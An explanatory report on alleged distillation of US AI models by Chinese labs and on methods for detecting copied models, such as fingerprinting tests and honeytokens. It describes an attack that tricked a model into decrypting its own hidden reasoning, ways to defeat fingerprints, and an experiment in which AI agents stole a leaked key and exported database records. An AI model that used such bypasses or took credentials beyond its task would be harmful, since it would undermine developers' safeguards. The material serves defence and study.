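OpenAI repeated the accusation to American lawmakers in February 2026, describing "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on its work, according to Computer Weekly. Just Security reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. That claim is more specific than anything OpenAI said in 2025, but code for querying a model doesn't show how much of R1 came from the model's answers. DeepSeek probably collected some of OpenAI's outputs. Whether R1 depended on them is still unknown, and no public evidence suggests that DeepSeek had OpenAI's weights.

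### What Anthropic found in its logs

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) breaks down the 16 million exchanges that the company attributed to three Chinese competitors and explains how Anthropic identified each competitor.

- **DeepSeek** held more than 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in step with one another, and details attached to the requests led Anthropic to particular researchers. Some prompts had Claude grade answers against a checklist, which produces the scores needed for reinforcement learning.
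- **Moonshot AI**, which makes the Kimi models, held more than 3.4 million, through hundreds of accounts. Details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax** held more than 13 million. Anthropic identified it from its requests and infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could not have noticed a resemblance. In all three cases the main evidence was Anthropic's own usage logs, with some corroboration from industry partners who had seen the same behaviour. The rivals' models and plans helped confirm the finding or explain the purpose of the behaviour.

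DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples it used to train smaller models to imitate R1. The exchanges are enough to teach a model particular skills but could not account for a whole model.

Later counts are much higher. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* covers a letter to senators about Alibaba. ThePrint and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) give figures from Anthropic's September report.

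| Company | Exchanges in earlier reports | Exchanges in the September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million from April to June | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | No figure | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
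| Xiaomi | No figure | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The rise may reflect more distillation, better detection or both, and the periods differ too much for a fair ranking. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, describes Anthropic's earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified, even though SCSP favours stronger protection against distillation.

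*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that some of the later traffic came from Moonshot forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers, rather than from bulk collection. In ten days, Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, about what an ordinary customer might send. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with selected users who reached it through other companies' programming assistants.

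If Anthropic is right, anyone who compared Kimi's online service with Claude during those ten days might sometimes have been comparing Claude with itself. An investigator should therefore test the rival's published weights, if there are any, on a machine not connected to the rival's service.

Moonshot declined to comment on the September allegations, and DeepSeek did not answer a request for comment Bloomberg sent outside office hours. Jacob Klein, who leads threat research at Anthropic, told Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its models, but objects to distillation done without permission.

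Anthropic said in October that early results from its countermeasures showed distillers getting 90% to 99% less data, EconoTimes reports. If that holds, distillation would be a weaker explanation for a close match between a rival's future model and a new Claude model.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and Fortune (2026) described it as matching Anthropic's Mythos months ahead of schedule. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" but would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled anything (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

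In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts criticized the government for offering no evidence. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that his company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 came out on the 15th. The short gap is a good argument against K3 having been built on Fable from the start, but a weaker one against Moonshot having used Fable's outputs at the end of training, when a few thousand good examples can change how a model behaves. It also doesn't address whether Moonshot used older Claude models.

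K3's weak points are more informative than its speed. It scored close to Fable 5 on popular tests, but an independent British test found it far behind the leading models at hacking, and it also lagged in mathematics. The Decoder suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. American developers restrict what their models will say about hacking, so a distiller would have trouble collecting those answers. But the gaps could equally mean that Moonshot put its effort elsewhere. They are evidence against stolen weights, because a copy of Fable should be about as good as Fable at everything.

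*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) explains another campaign, which OpenAI described in September. OpenAI's system gave users an encrypted copy of a model's reasoning. The attackers pasted it into a second conversation and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It blamed the core of the campaign on people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence. K3 had already launched when the attackers sent these prompts, so the prompts could not have caused the disputed resemblance.

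### Models that give the wrong name

In December 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, and in one informal test it did so in five answers out of eight. This is weak evidence of distillation and even weaker evidence of stolen weights, although many people took it as proof of copying.

A language model has no way to look up who made it. It produces a likely continuation of the conversation, based on its training text. Since late 2022 people have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, so the most common reply to "Which AI are you?" in web text may well be "ChatGPT". Developers normally correct this with extra training or hidden instructions that supply the right name. If they do it carelessly, or somebody runs the model without the instructions, it can still call itself ChatGPT.

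Models from companies with no need to steal from each other have also responded as if they were a rival's. In 2023 xAI's Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies, and an xAI engineer explained that the team had accidentally picked up ChatGPT's outputs from the web. Google's Gemini, asked in Chinese, sometimes claimed to be a model from the Chinese company Baidu. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Kun Li et al., 2024) tested 27 models and found that seven were confused about their identity. It attributed the confusion to models making things up, not to copying.

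The name a model gives itself is also one of the easiest things for a thief to change, so wrong names might be no more common among stolen models than among honestly built ones. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1, and a wrong name would leave the odds of theft roughly unchanged. But if a rival is secretly forwarding requests to Claude, a chatbot that says it is Claude may be correct.

### Why this signal comes late

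A developer can't notice a resemblance until the rival releases its model publicly. The computing needed to release a model from stolen weights could be done within days, but a company that wants to hide the source would first alter the model, which might take weeks or months. Stolen methods take longer because the rival has to rebuild them in its own code, wait for its next large training run and then test the result. A year between the theft and the release would not be surprising.

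Someone then has to examine the model closely enough to notice a resemblance as well as a good score. If the rival publishes the model's weights, outsiders can run formal tests for shared ancestry. If the rival offers the model only through a website, outsiders can study only its answers, and the rival can change the model at any time. A thief can also reduce the resemblance by training the model further before releasing it.

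A thief may also never release anything. If a company uses a stolen model only to write code, check experiments or produce training data, the developer has no rival product to compare with its own.

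## Tests of whether a suspect model is a copy

Two models can give similar answers for many innocent reasons, so a developer that suspects theft needs a more specific test. It can look for a fingerprint, a trait that its model already has and that copies tend to inherit. A useful fingerprint is rare among unrelated models and survives if a thief trains the stolen model further, merges it with another or stores its weights at lower precision.

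The developer can examine its own model in full, so its choice of test depends on what the rival exposes. The rival may expose its model's weights, the probability the model gives each token, or only the text it generates. A copy is hardest to identify from text alone.

### Comparing the weights

The most reliable evidence comes from the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these small processing elements, each with its own row of weights. Their order does not affect the model's answers, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves its behavior unchanged. Training starts from random numbers, so chance decides which unit ends up doing what. A copy has the same order as the original, while the positions of similar units in two models with different random starts would match only by chance, even if both learned from identical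 data.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this fact.

1. Take the same layer from both models and compare every unit in one with every unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the units' original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d is the difference in position between the two units in a pair.
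4. Convert r into a p-value, the chance that two independently trained models would match at least this well. The formula t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) gives a number whose distribution statisticians know.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

If every unit pairs with the unit in the same position, every d is 0 and r is 1. r stays close to 0 between unrelated models. Meta's Llama models with 7 billion weights have 11,008 units in each of these layers, so even an r of 0.05 would occur by chance less than once in ten million comparisons.

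The p-values are exact, so a developer that flags only results below 0.001 will wrongly flag one unrelated model in 1,000. This holds however the rival trained its model, as long as the developer trained its own in a standard way.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same design as the 7-billion-weight Llama, which make 210 pairs. In all 69 pairs with a common ancestor, the p-value was extremely small, often below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of what the software could represent. Unrelated pairs gave ordinary values such as 0.16 and 0.60. The related models included Llemma, which had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's own training. The test also confirmed that Miqu, Mistral's leaked model, came from Llama 2, so the pattern was still detectable after quantisation as well as after extra training.

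To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests did not link them. The lowest p-value was 0.027, which is unremarkable among 16.

This test classifies a distilled model as independent because its training began from its own random weights. That helps a developer find out whether a rival took its weights or only collected its answers. But the test will also miss a thief who releases only a new model trained on the stolen model's answers.

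A thief can defeat the basic test by reordering the units, which is easy and doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version. In many models each unit has two rows of weights that have to be moved together, so this test matches the two models' units twice, once using each set of rows, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Unlike the basic test, it doesn't give exact p-values, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models resembled those of a test that does. It still detected a copy after the researchers replaced any one of the copy's 32 layers with a wider one trained from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers Meta had used from the larger Llama 3.1 model to make two smaller ones.

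### The order of the training data

If the rival keeps its weights secret, the developer can test what the suspect model has memorised. A language model memorises some of its training text, and tends to retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle the text before training, so its order is random. An independently trained model could match that order only by chance, but a copy should predict the later passages slightly better than the earlier ones.

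Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, named their test after the palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing remain beneath the new. The statistic is another rank correlation:

ρ(log pᵢ − log qᵢ, tᵢ)

For each training passage i, pᵢ is the probability that the suspect model gives to the passage, and tᵢ is the passage's place in the original model's training order. Some passages are easier for any model to predict, so the test subtracts qᵢ, the probability that an unrelated reference model gives to the same passage. If the suspect is independent of the original, ρ, the correlation between these differences and the training order, should be close to zero.

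Even for a real copy, the correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With 10,000 passages, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.01 about 16% of the time, but with a million passages the probability falls to roughly 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had made from the open Pythia and OLMo model families, by further training or by averaging several trained versions. At a p-value threshold of 0.001, the test recognised 38 of them. The three it missed were small models that further training had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also showed, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, that a Pythia model researchers often use had apparently been trained on a different version of the data than its documentation stated.

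The test can work without token probabilities. The developer gives the suspect the start of a passage and checks whether it produces the right next token. With one try on each of three million passages, the test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an unmodified OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Limits on the number of requests could still make the test impractical.

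If a developer has only text that it suspects came from its model, such as a collection of posts, it can repeat the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order. It then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained versions do. With OLMo models of 7 billion weights and 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was about 0.001, but results varied widely. Repeating even 1% of the training of a leading model would be expensive.

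The developer must have kept a record of the order of its training data, and outsiders can't check the result without seeing some of that record. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia pages.

A very low p-value rules out coincidence but may not rule out distillation. A model trained on the original's answers is not fully independent of the original's training, and might carry a faint trace of that training's order. The 41 models all started from the original's weights, so they don't show how strong such a trace would be.

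### Questions the original gets wrong

Related models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses this tendency to test a suspect model that returns only text. The method, also called Stemma, treats a model as dividing all possible questions into regions, one for each answer it would choose. Further training shifts the borders between regions, but questions far from a border should keep their answers.

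To build the fingerprint, Stemma asks the original 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. It keeps questions on which the original

- chooses a wrong answer, since unrelated models often share right ones;
- chooses the same wrong answer when the options appear in a different order;
- prefers that answer by a clear margin; and
- differs from an unrelated model, which usually chooses something else.

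The 40 best questions form the fingerprint. The developer puts each to the suspect four times, rotating the options, and calculates the share of answers that match:

A = matching answers ÷ (40 × 4)

In one example, the original was Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. A version with further training gave the same answer as the original to 39 of the 40 chosen questions. An unrelated model matched the original on 10, which is what random guessing would produce. With 40 questions picked at random, the two models matched it on 32 and 21, so most of the test's ability to tell a copy from an unrelated model comes from choosing the questions well.

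Zhang and colleagues compared 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a false positive rate of 1%, Stemma recognised 87.8% of the related pairs. The benchmark included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled models, so the rate for any one type could be higher or lower. In a second benchmark, they gave the suspects different hidden instructions, reference documents or settings, as a company might when it builds a product. Stemma recognised 93.5% of the related pairs in that benchmark. Each check took 38 seconds of computing.

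The "distilled" models in this benchmark started from the original's weights and then learned from a different, usually stronger, model. The result shows that a copy remains recognisable after this training. It doesn't show whether Stemma would flag a rival with its own weights that learned from the original's answers, which is the kind of distillation American developers complain about. Such a rival could pick up the original's mistakes too.

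A text-only test would also flag a service that secretly forwards questions to the original, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing.

### What is lost without the weights

*SoK* (2025), a survey of fingerprinting, introduced LeaFBench, a common benchmark of 149 models and deployments derived from seven original models and covering 13 kinds of modification. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare tests that need different levels of access to the suspect model. REEF, which examines the suspect's internal activity, recognised 63.4% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. The best text-only test recognised 36.6%, and four others recognised between 22.7% and 32.9%.

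Another measure, the AUC, is the chance that a test scores a random pair of related models above a random pair of unrelated ones. Random guessing would score 0.5. REEF scored 0.896, and the best text-only test scored 0.720.

That text-only test was Shao and colleagues' own method, ZeroPrint. It replaces a few words in a prompt with similar ones and measures how much the meaning of the answer changes. It uses several such changes to estimate a gradient, which describes how sensitive the model is to its input. Shao and colleagues argue mathematically that a gradient preserves more information about the weights than the answer does. Their proof covers a single simple unit, not a whole language model, but ZeroPrint beat the other text-only tests on this benchmark.

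A suspect model can be tested without access to its token probabilities. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which adds odd strings of text to a prompt until the original model is slightly more likely to output one particular word than another. About 300 such prompts make a fingerprint, and the test counts how many of these word preferences the suspect shares. LLMPrint did nearly as well when it estimated the preferences from repeated answers as when it read the probabilities directly.

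| Test | Access to the suspect | Related models recognised | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | All 69 pairs | Whatever the developer chooses |
| REEF, as tested by Shao and colleagues | Internal activity | 63% | 1% |
| Order of training data (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 38 of 41 | 0.1% |
| LLMPrint (Hu and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 90–97% after further training, 88–96% after quantisation | 0–0.6% |
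| LLMPrint (Hu and colleagues) | Text | 87–96% after further training, 81–98% after quantisation | 0–1.5% |
| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | Text | 88% | 1% |
| ZeroPrint (Shao and colleagues) | Text | 37% | 1% |

The rows come from different sets of models, so they don't give a fair ranking. Researchers also tend to report better results for their own methods than others later find. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMPrint, it recognised only 7% of related pairs. They had used a cut-down version to save computing, but ZeroPrint's result fell too, to 19%.

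Much of the difference came from the wrapper that chat services put around a user's question. Zhang and colleagues had built many of the fingerprints without one. When they removed it from the suspects too, the result for a rival method that Nikolic and colleagues published in 2025 rose from 19% to 82%, close to Stemma's 90%. A developer can't remove the wrapper from a competitor's service, so the lower figures are probably more realistic.

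Nikolic and colleagues' method, which counts how often two models choose the same next token, can also produce false positives. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to two Pythia models that had been trained separately on almost the same text. The two models agreed on 80% of tokens, while one of them agreed with a model made directly from it on only 77%. The method would have classified the two separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

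### What a match is worth

Suppose a developer again starts from a 2% chance that a particular rival has its weights, but now uses a test that recognises 80% of copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent models. By Bayes' rule, the chance of theft after a match is:

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 94%

If the test found no match, the chance of theft would fall from 2% to about 0.4%.

A test's false positive rate matters more here than the share of copies it recognises. Stemma recognises more than 80% of copies, but at a 1% false positive rate, a match raises the probability that the suspect model is a copy to only about 64%. A ZeroPrint match raises it to about 43%.

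Screening many models makes false alarms likely. If a developer runs the 0.1% test on 1,000 models that aren't copies, it should expect one false alarm, and has a 63% chance of at least one. If it screens 10,000 public models and only one is a copy, it should expect ten false alarms, and each match has about a 7% chance of being the copy. If the test gives exact p-values, the developer can make false alarms unlikely by setting the threshold at one in a million, which a real copy will often still pass.

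Tests without exact p-values can't support such strict thresholds yet. Zhang and colleagues had 672 unrelated pairs, so one false alarm would have meant a false-alarm rate of 0.15%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 independent comparisons with no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation.

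### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

People have used such evidence in three public disputes. In each, anyone could download the original model's weights, so the question was whether the accused had hidden where their model came from. A match with unreleased weights would be much more serious.

In late May 2024 three student developers, two of them at Stanford University, released Llama3-V, a model that works with images as well as text. They said it cost less than $500 to train. Users soon noticed that its structure and code nearly matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University had published days earlier. Llama3-V's weights also ran with MiniCPM's code once someone changed a few names.

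The most striking evidence was an ability ModelBest had not announced. Its team had taught MiniCPM to read characters on bamboo slips more than 2,000 years old, using images they had scanned and labelled themselves and never released. Llama3-V could read the slips too, and made some of the same mistakes. Independent developers would be very unlikely to give a model this skill by accident. Within a week, two of the three students apologised and withdrew the model, saying the third had written the code.

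The ability to read the bamboo slips worked as a fingerprint because it was rare and arbitrary, and because the students did not know about it. Distillation could have passed on this ability only if somebody had asked MiniCPM about the slips, and the matching weights and code already explained why both models had it.

### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group had measured the spread of the weights in certain parts of each layer and compared how it changed from the first layer to the last in each model. The two models' patterns had a correlation of 0.927.

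Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had developed Pangu by training another company's model further. It said its team had designed the architecture and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code from others and said it had followed the licences. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then accused colleagues of copying, but nobody has publicly verified the writer's identity.

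HonestAGI's figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the method reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers, one per layer, which may rise and fall similarly in many models. Critics reported correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying. The order of thousands of hidden units is much harder to match by chance.

A better test would have to allow for upcycling, in which a developer copies parts of a smaller model several times to start a larger one. Pangu has about five times as many weights as the Qwen model. *AWM*, a method from 2026, compares weight matrices and aims to recognise copies even after upcycling, pruning and heavy further training. The dispute over Pangu remains publicly unresolved.

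### Solar and GLM

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that a competitor, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he found a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm layers, which keep the numbers passing through a model at a manageable scale. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to develop Korean models, and the government was due to eliminate one team that month, according to Digital Today.

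Upstage answered within a day or so at a public meeting in Seoul, which KoreaTechDesk describes as an on-site verification. It showed records and saved versions from Solar's training, which a company that had only adapted someone else's model would struggle to produce. It also explained that some code it had published with the model came from an open-source project. The licence allowed the reuse, and Upstage corrected the credit. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute had ended with a public apology by 6 January.

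Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains the flaw in the original claim. Ko had compared LayerNorm weights using cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how closely their directions match. In almost every model, these weights are mostly positive and close in value, so the arrows point in roughly the same direction whether or not the models are related.

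Two long lists of unrelated numbers that both average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.09, have a cosine similarity of about 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.09²), or 97%, almost exactly the figure that caused the dispute. Subtracting the average from each list first lowers the similarity to about zero. LayerNorm also makes up only about four in every million of Solar's weights, so even a real match there would be weak evidence about the rest.

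Another team in the same project faced a stronger accusation. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports that the image-processing part of Naver Cloud's model had a cosine similarity of over 99.5% with the same part of an Alibaba Qwen model. The Pearson correlation, which subtracts the averages, was also above 98.9%, so a shared average can't explain the match. Naver acknowledged that it had used an outside component.

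Only one of the two comparisons was evidence of copying, though both produced impressive percentages. VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports calls from the industry for a proper verification system. A simple first step would be to run any such comparison on several unrelated models before publishing an accusation.

### When the thief tries to remove the fingerprint

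Most published error rates were measured on copies whose makers were not trying to hide the copying, but a thief would try to hide it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and defeated all of them while keeping the models useful.

Hu and colleagues found that a thief who had the exact LLMPrint prompts could evade detection completely, while one who knew only the general method almost always failed. A developer should therefore keep its test questions secret and avoid using them all on one suspect, because the rival can record them. Stemma's published version takes its questions from a public test, so a thief could train the stolen model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test it against such a thief, and suggest using private questions instead.

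Removing a fingerprint from the weights is probably harder if the developer can run several kinds of test, since a change that defeats one may not defeat the others. But a thief that never publishes the weights can leave them alone and change only what its service returns, adjusting the output until it passes the tests it knows about. If a rival has had time to prepare, failure to find a match is therefore weak evidence that it didn't steal the model.

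## Honeytokens and marks that reveal stolen material in use

Those tests need no preparation, but a developer can also plant something in advance whose only purpose is to reveal copying, much as a map maker might draw a street that doesn't exist and look for it on a rival's map. A honeytoken is a decoy file, credential or record with no legitimate use, so any use of it is a warning. A watermark is a mark that the developer places in a model or file to recognise or trace copies.

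### How a honeytoken works

1. The developer makes a decoy that looks worth stealing, such as a password for a server that holds nothing real.
2. It puts the decoy where a thief would find it but employees have no reason to use it.
3. It records where it put the decoy and when, and plants a different one in each place.
4. It waits. If somebody uses the decoy, the developer looks it up in the record and learns which machine, folder or supplier the thief copied it from.

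*PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, credits the researcher Spitzner with formalising the idea of honeytokens. Spitzner listed fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest later added honeywords, which are false passwords stored next to a user's real one. A thief who cracks the stolen password file can't tell which password is real, and logging in with a false one alerts the owner. If 19 of an account's 20 passwords are false, a thief who picks one at random has a 95% chance of alerting the owner.

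Some honeytokens trigger an alert when somebody uses them. For a false password, the server that checks it sends the alert. A document can include an image that the reader's computer has to fetch from a web address the developer monitors. Canarytokens, an online service, supplies decoy web addresses, documents and domain names. Looking up one of these domain names can trigger an alert even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow.

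Other planted items send no signal, so the developer has to recognise them in somebody else's product. They work even when the thief stays offline, but only if the thief releases something and the developer examines it.

| Planted item | How the developer learns of the theft | How a thief can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| False credential in a code store | Somebody tries to log in with it | Never trying it |
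| Document with a hidden web address | The address receives a request when somebody opens the document | Opening it offline |
| Pointless setting in training code | The setting appears in a rival's published code | Rewriting the code, or not publishing it |
| Different mark in each copy of the weights | The developer finds the mark in a leaked file | Keeping the file private, or removing the mark |
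| Marked answers from the developer's model | A rival's model shows traces of them | Rewording or discarding the answers |

Decoys should be chosen to suit how people steal. Linwei Ding pasted Google's documents into Apple Notes, which would probably have removed a hidden image but kept a false password written in the text. A photograph of a screen would also preserve the password.

### How often intruders take the bait

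In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had AI agents attack a mock database. In two sessions, decoys sat near a page that leaked a real key. The agent ignored the decoys both times, took the real key and exported the records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then replaced the leak with a decoy key. An agent running on a smaller model used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions. Removing the leak without adding a decoy also prevented every export, so the decoy added detection but no measurable protection. A developer that wants to detect intruders should therefore put decoys where a thief has to look.

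Alerts from decoys can be fast. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, the system was refusing an intruder's requests for real data about 0.3 seconds after the intruder began logging in to a decoy server. These results come from one artificial target and models far weaker than today's best. The agents in the 20 sessions also knew in advance where to find the page with the decoy key.

The experiment also produced a false alarm. Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent the correct key, but the agent found the decoy, used it instead and lost its access. AI developers run many such agents on their own code, so they can't assume that only a thief would use a decoy. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as blocking the user for 15 minutes.

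Decoys also affect human attackers. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) studied 123 people who test organisations' defences for a living. Each attacked a simulated network of 50 real machines, and about half of the participants also faced 50 decoys. The decoys changed attackers' behaviour most when the researchers had warned them that the network might contain deception. In *The Moonraker Study*, a separate controlled test, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception on individual machines kept participants from completing a data theft.

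The strongest result came from an experiment on insiders reported in *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception. Students played bankers who could earn extra commission by improperly passing customers to a private lender, and the researchers mixed in fake loan requests that promised large commissions. When fakes made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all of the misuse. But the students were working through a list of loans, while an engineer who steals one training method might never encounter a decoy.

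### How many decoys to plant

If a folder holds m real credentials and k decoys, and a thief picks one at random, the chance of an alarm is:

k ÷ (m + k)

If a thief picks one credential at random from 45 real ones and five decoys, the chance of picking a decoy is 10%. This assumes that the thief can't tell them apart. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) notes that decoys made from a template can have a recognisable length, opening characters or built-in check digits. Its method generates decoys from statistics on which characters follow which in real credentials. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) tested two ways of disguising which machines on a network were decoys. Participants attacked about as many machines as they did without the disguises, but more of those machines were decoys.

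Now suppose a developer plants ten decoys in different places, each with a 10% chance of catching a given thief. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

It would take 22 decoys to have a 90% chance of catching a thief. That figure assumes each decoy works independently of the others, which is optimistic because a thief who opens everything on a disconnected computer avoids every decoy that relies on sending an alert. If 40% of thieves work that way, ten decoys catch only about 39% of all thieves, and even a thousand can't catch more than 60%. Planting items that the developer can recognise in a rival's product would therefore help more than adding more decoys that send alerts.

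More decoys also mean more false alarms. If there is a 1% chance each year that an employee or automated program touches a given decoy by accident, 22 decoys give about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A security team can easily investigate one alert every few years, but the rate could be much higher where AI agents search the same folders.

### Google and Bing, 2010–2011

Google used planted material to test whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results. Search Engine Land's *Google* dates the first grounds for suspicion to about May 2010, when Google's engineers noticed that Bing found the right page for unusual misspellings, such as "torsoraphy" for the eyelid operation tarsorrhaphy, without correcting the spelling. That October, Bing's top ten results also began to overlap much more with Google's.

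A good search engine might improve in this way by itself, so Google made up about 100 searches that almost nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and wrote code to put an unrelated page at the top of its results for each one. From 17 December, about 20 engineers ran the searches at home in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, with Bing's toolbar and the browser's site-suggestion feature switched on, and clicked the top result. By 31 December, some of the planted pages had appeared on Bing for the same searches. In all, this happened for seven to nine of the 100.

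Those few matches were strong evidence because the pages were unrelated to the search terms, so an independent search engine would not be expected to connect them. But Google needed to plant many searches to get a few matches. If each planted search had an 8% chance of producing a match, ten of them would have produced none 43% of the time.

Microsoft replied in Bing's *Setting the record straight*: "We do not copy results from any of our competitors." It said Bing used anonymous click records from consenting users as one of more than a thousand inputs. It also compared Google's test to click fraud, in which people generate fake clicks to mislead a system.

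The two accounts are mostly compatible. In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, Google engineer Matt Cutts wrote that the experiment proved clicks on Google influenced Bing's rankings, and that Microsoft was best placed to say how much. The test did not show that Bing read Google's results directly, because the engineers had clicked on them. It also couldn't measure the effect on ordinary searches, for which Bing had plenty of other information. An AI developer that plants odd answers in its model could face the same difficulty. Finding a few of them in a rival's model would show that the developer's answers had reached the rival, but not how much of the rival's ability came from them.

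### Rippling and Deel, 2025

Rippling and Deel are American companies that sell software for managing staff and payroll. In March 2025 Rippling sued Deel, alleging that Deel had paid Keith O'Brien, a Rippling employee in Dublin, to spy for it. Deel denies this.

In *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (2025), Rippling says its security team first noticed unusual activity by an employee, who had searched its systems for the word "Deel" an average of 23 times a day for four months. Internal monitoring had identified a suspect but not who was receiving the information.

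Rippling then sent a letter to Deel's chairman, its head of US legal affairs and an outside lawyer. The letter mentioned a channel called "d-defectors" on Slack, Rippling's internal messaging system, and implied that the messages there would interest Deel. Nobody had ever used the channel. Within hours, the suspected spy searched for it for the first time.

Rippling calls this proof that Deel's executives or lawyers ran the operation. If nobody else knew the channel's name, the search is good evidence that information from the letter reached the employee. It does not show which recipient passed the name on or how many people it went through. If Rippling had named a different empty channel in each letter, the search would have pointed to one of the three recipients.

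In April 2025 O'Brien said in a sworn statement that Deel's chief executive had recruited him and told him what to take. In January 2026 the US Justice Department was reported to be conducting a criminal investigation. Deel said it was unaware of one but would cooperate, according to Slashdot's *Justice Department Opens Criminal Probe Into Silicon Valley Spy Allegations*. In February Judge Charles Breyer allowed Rippling's racketeering and trade-secret claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026).

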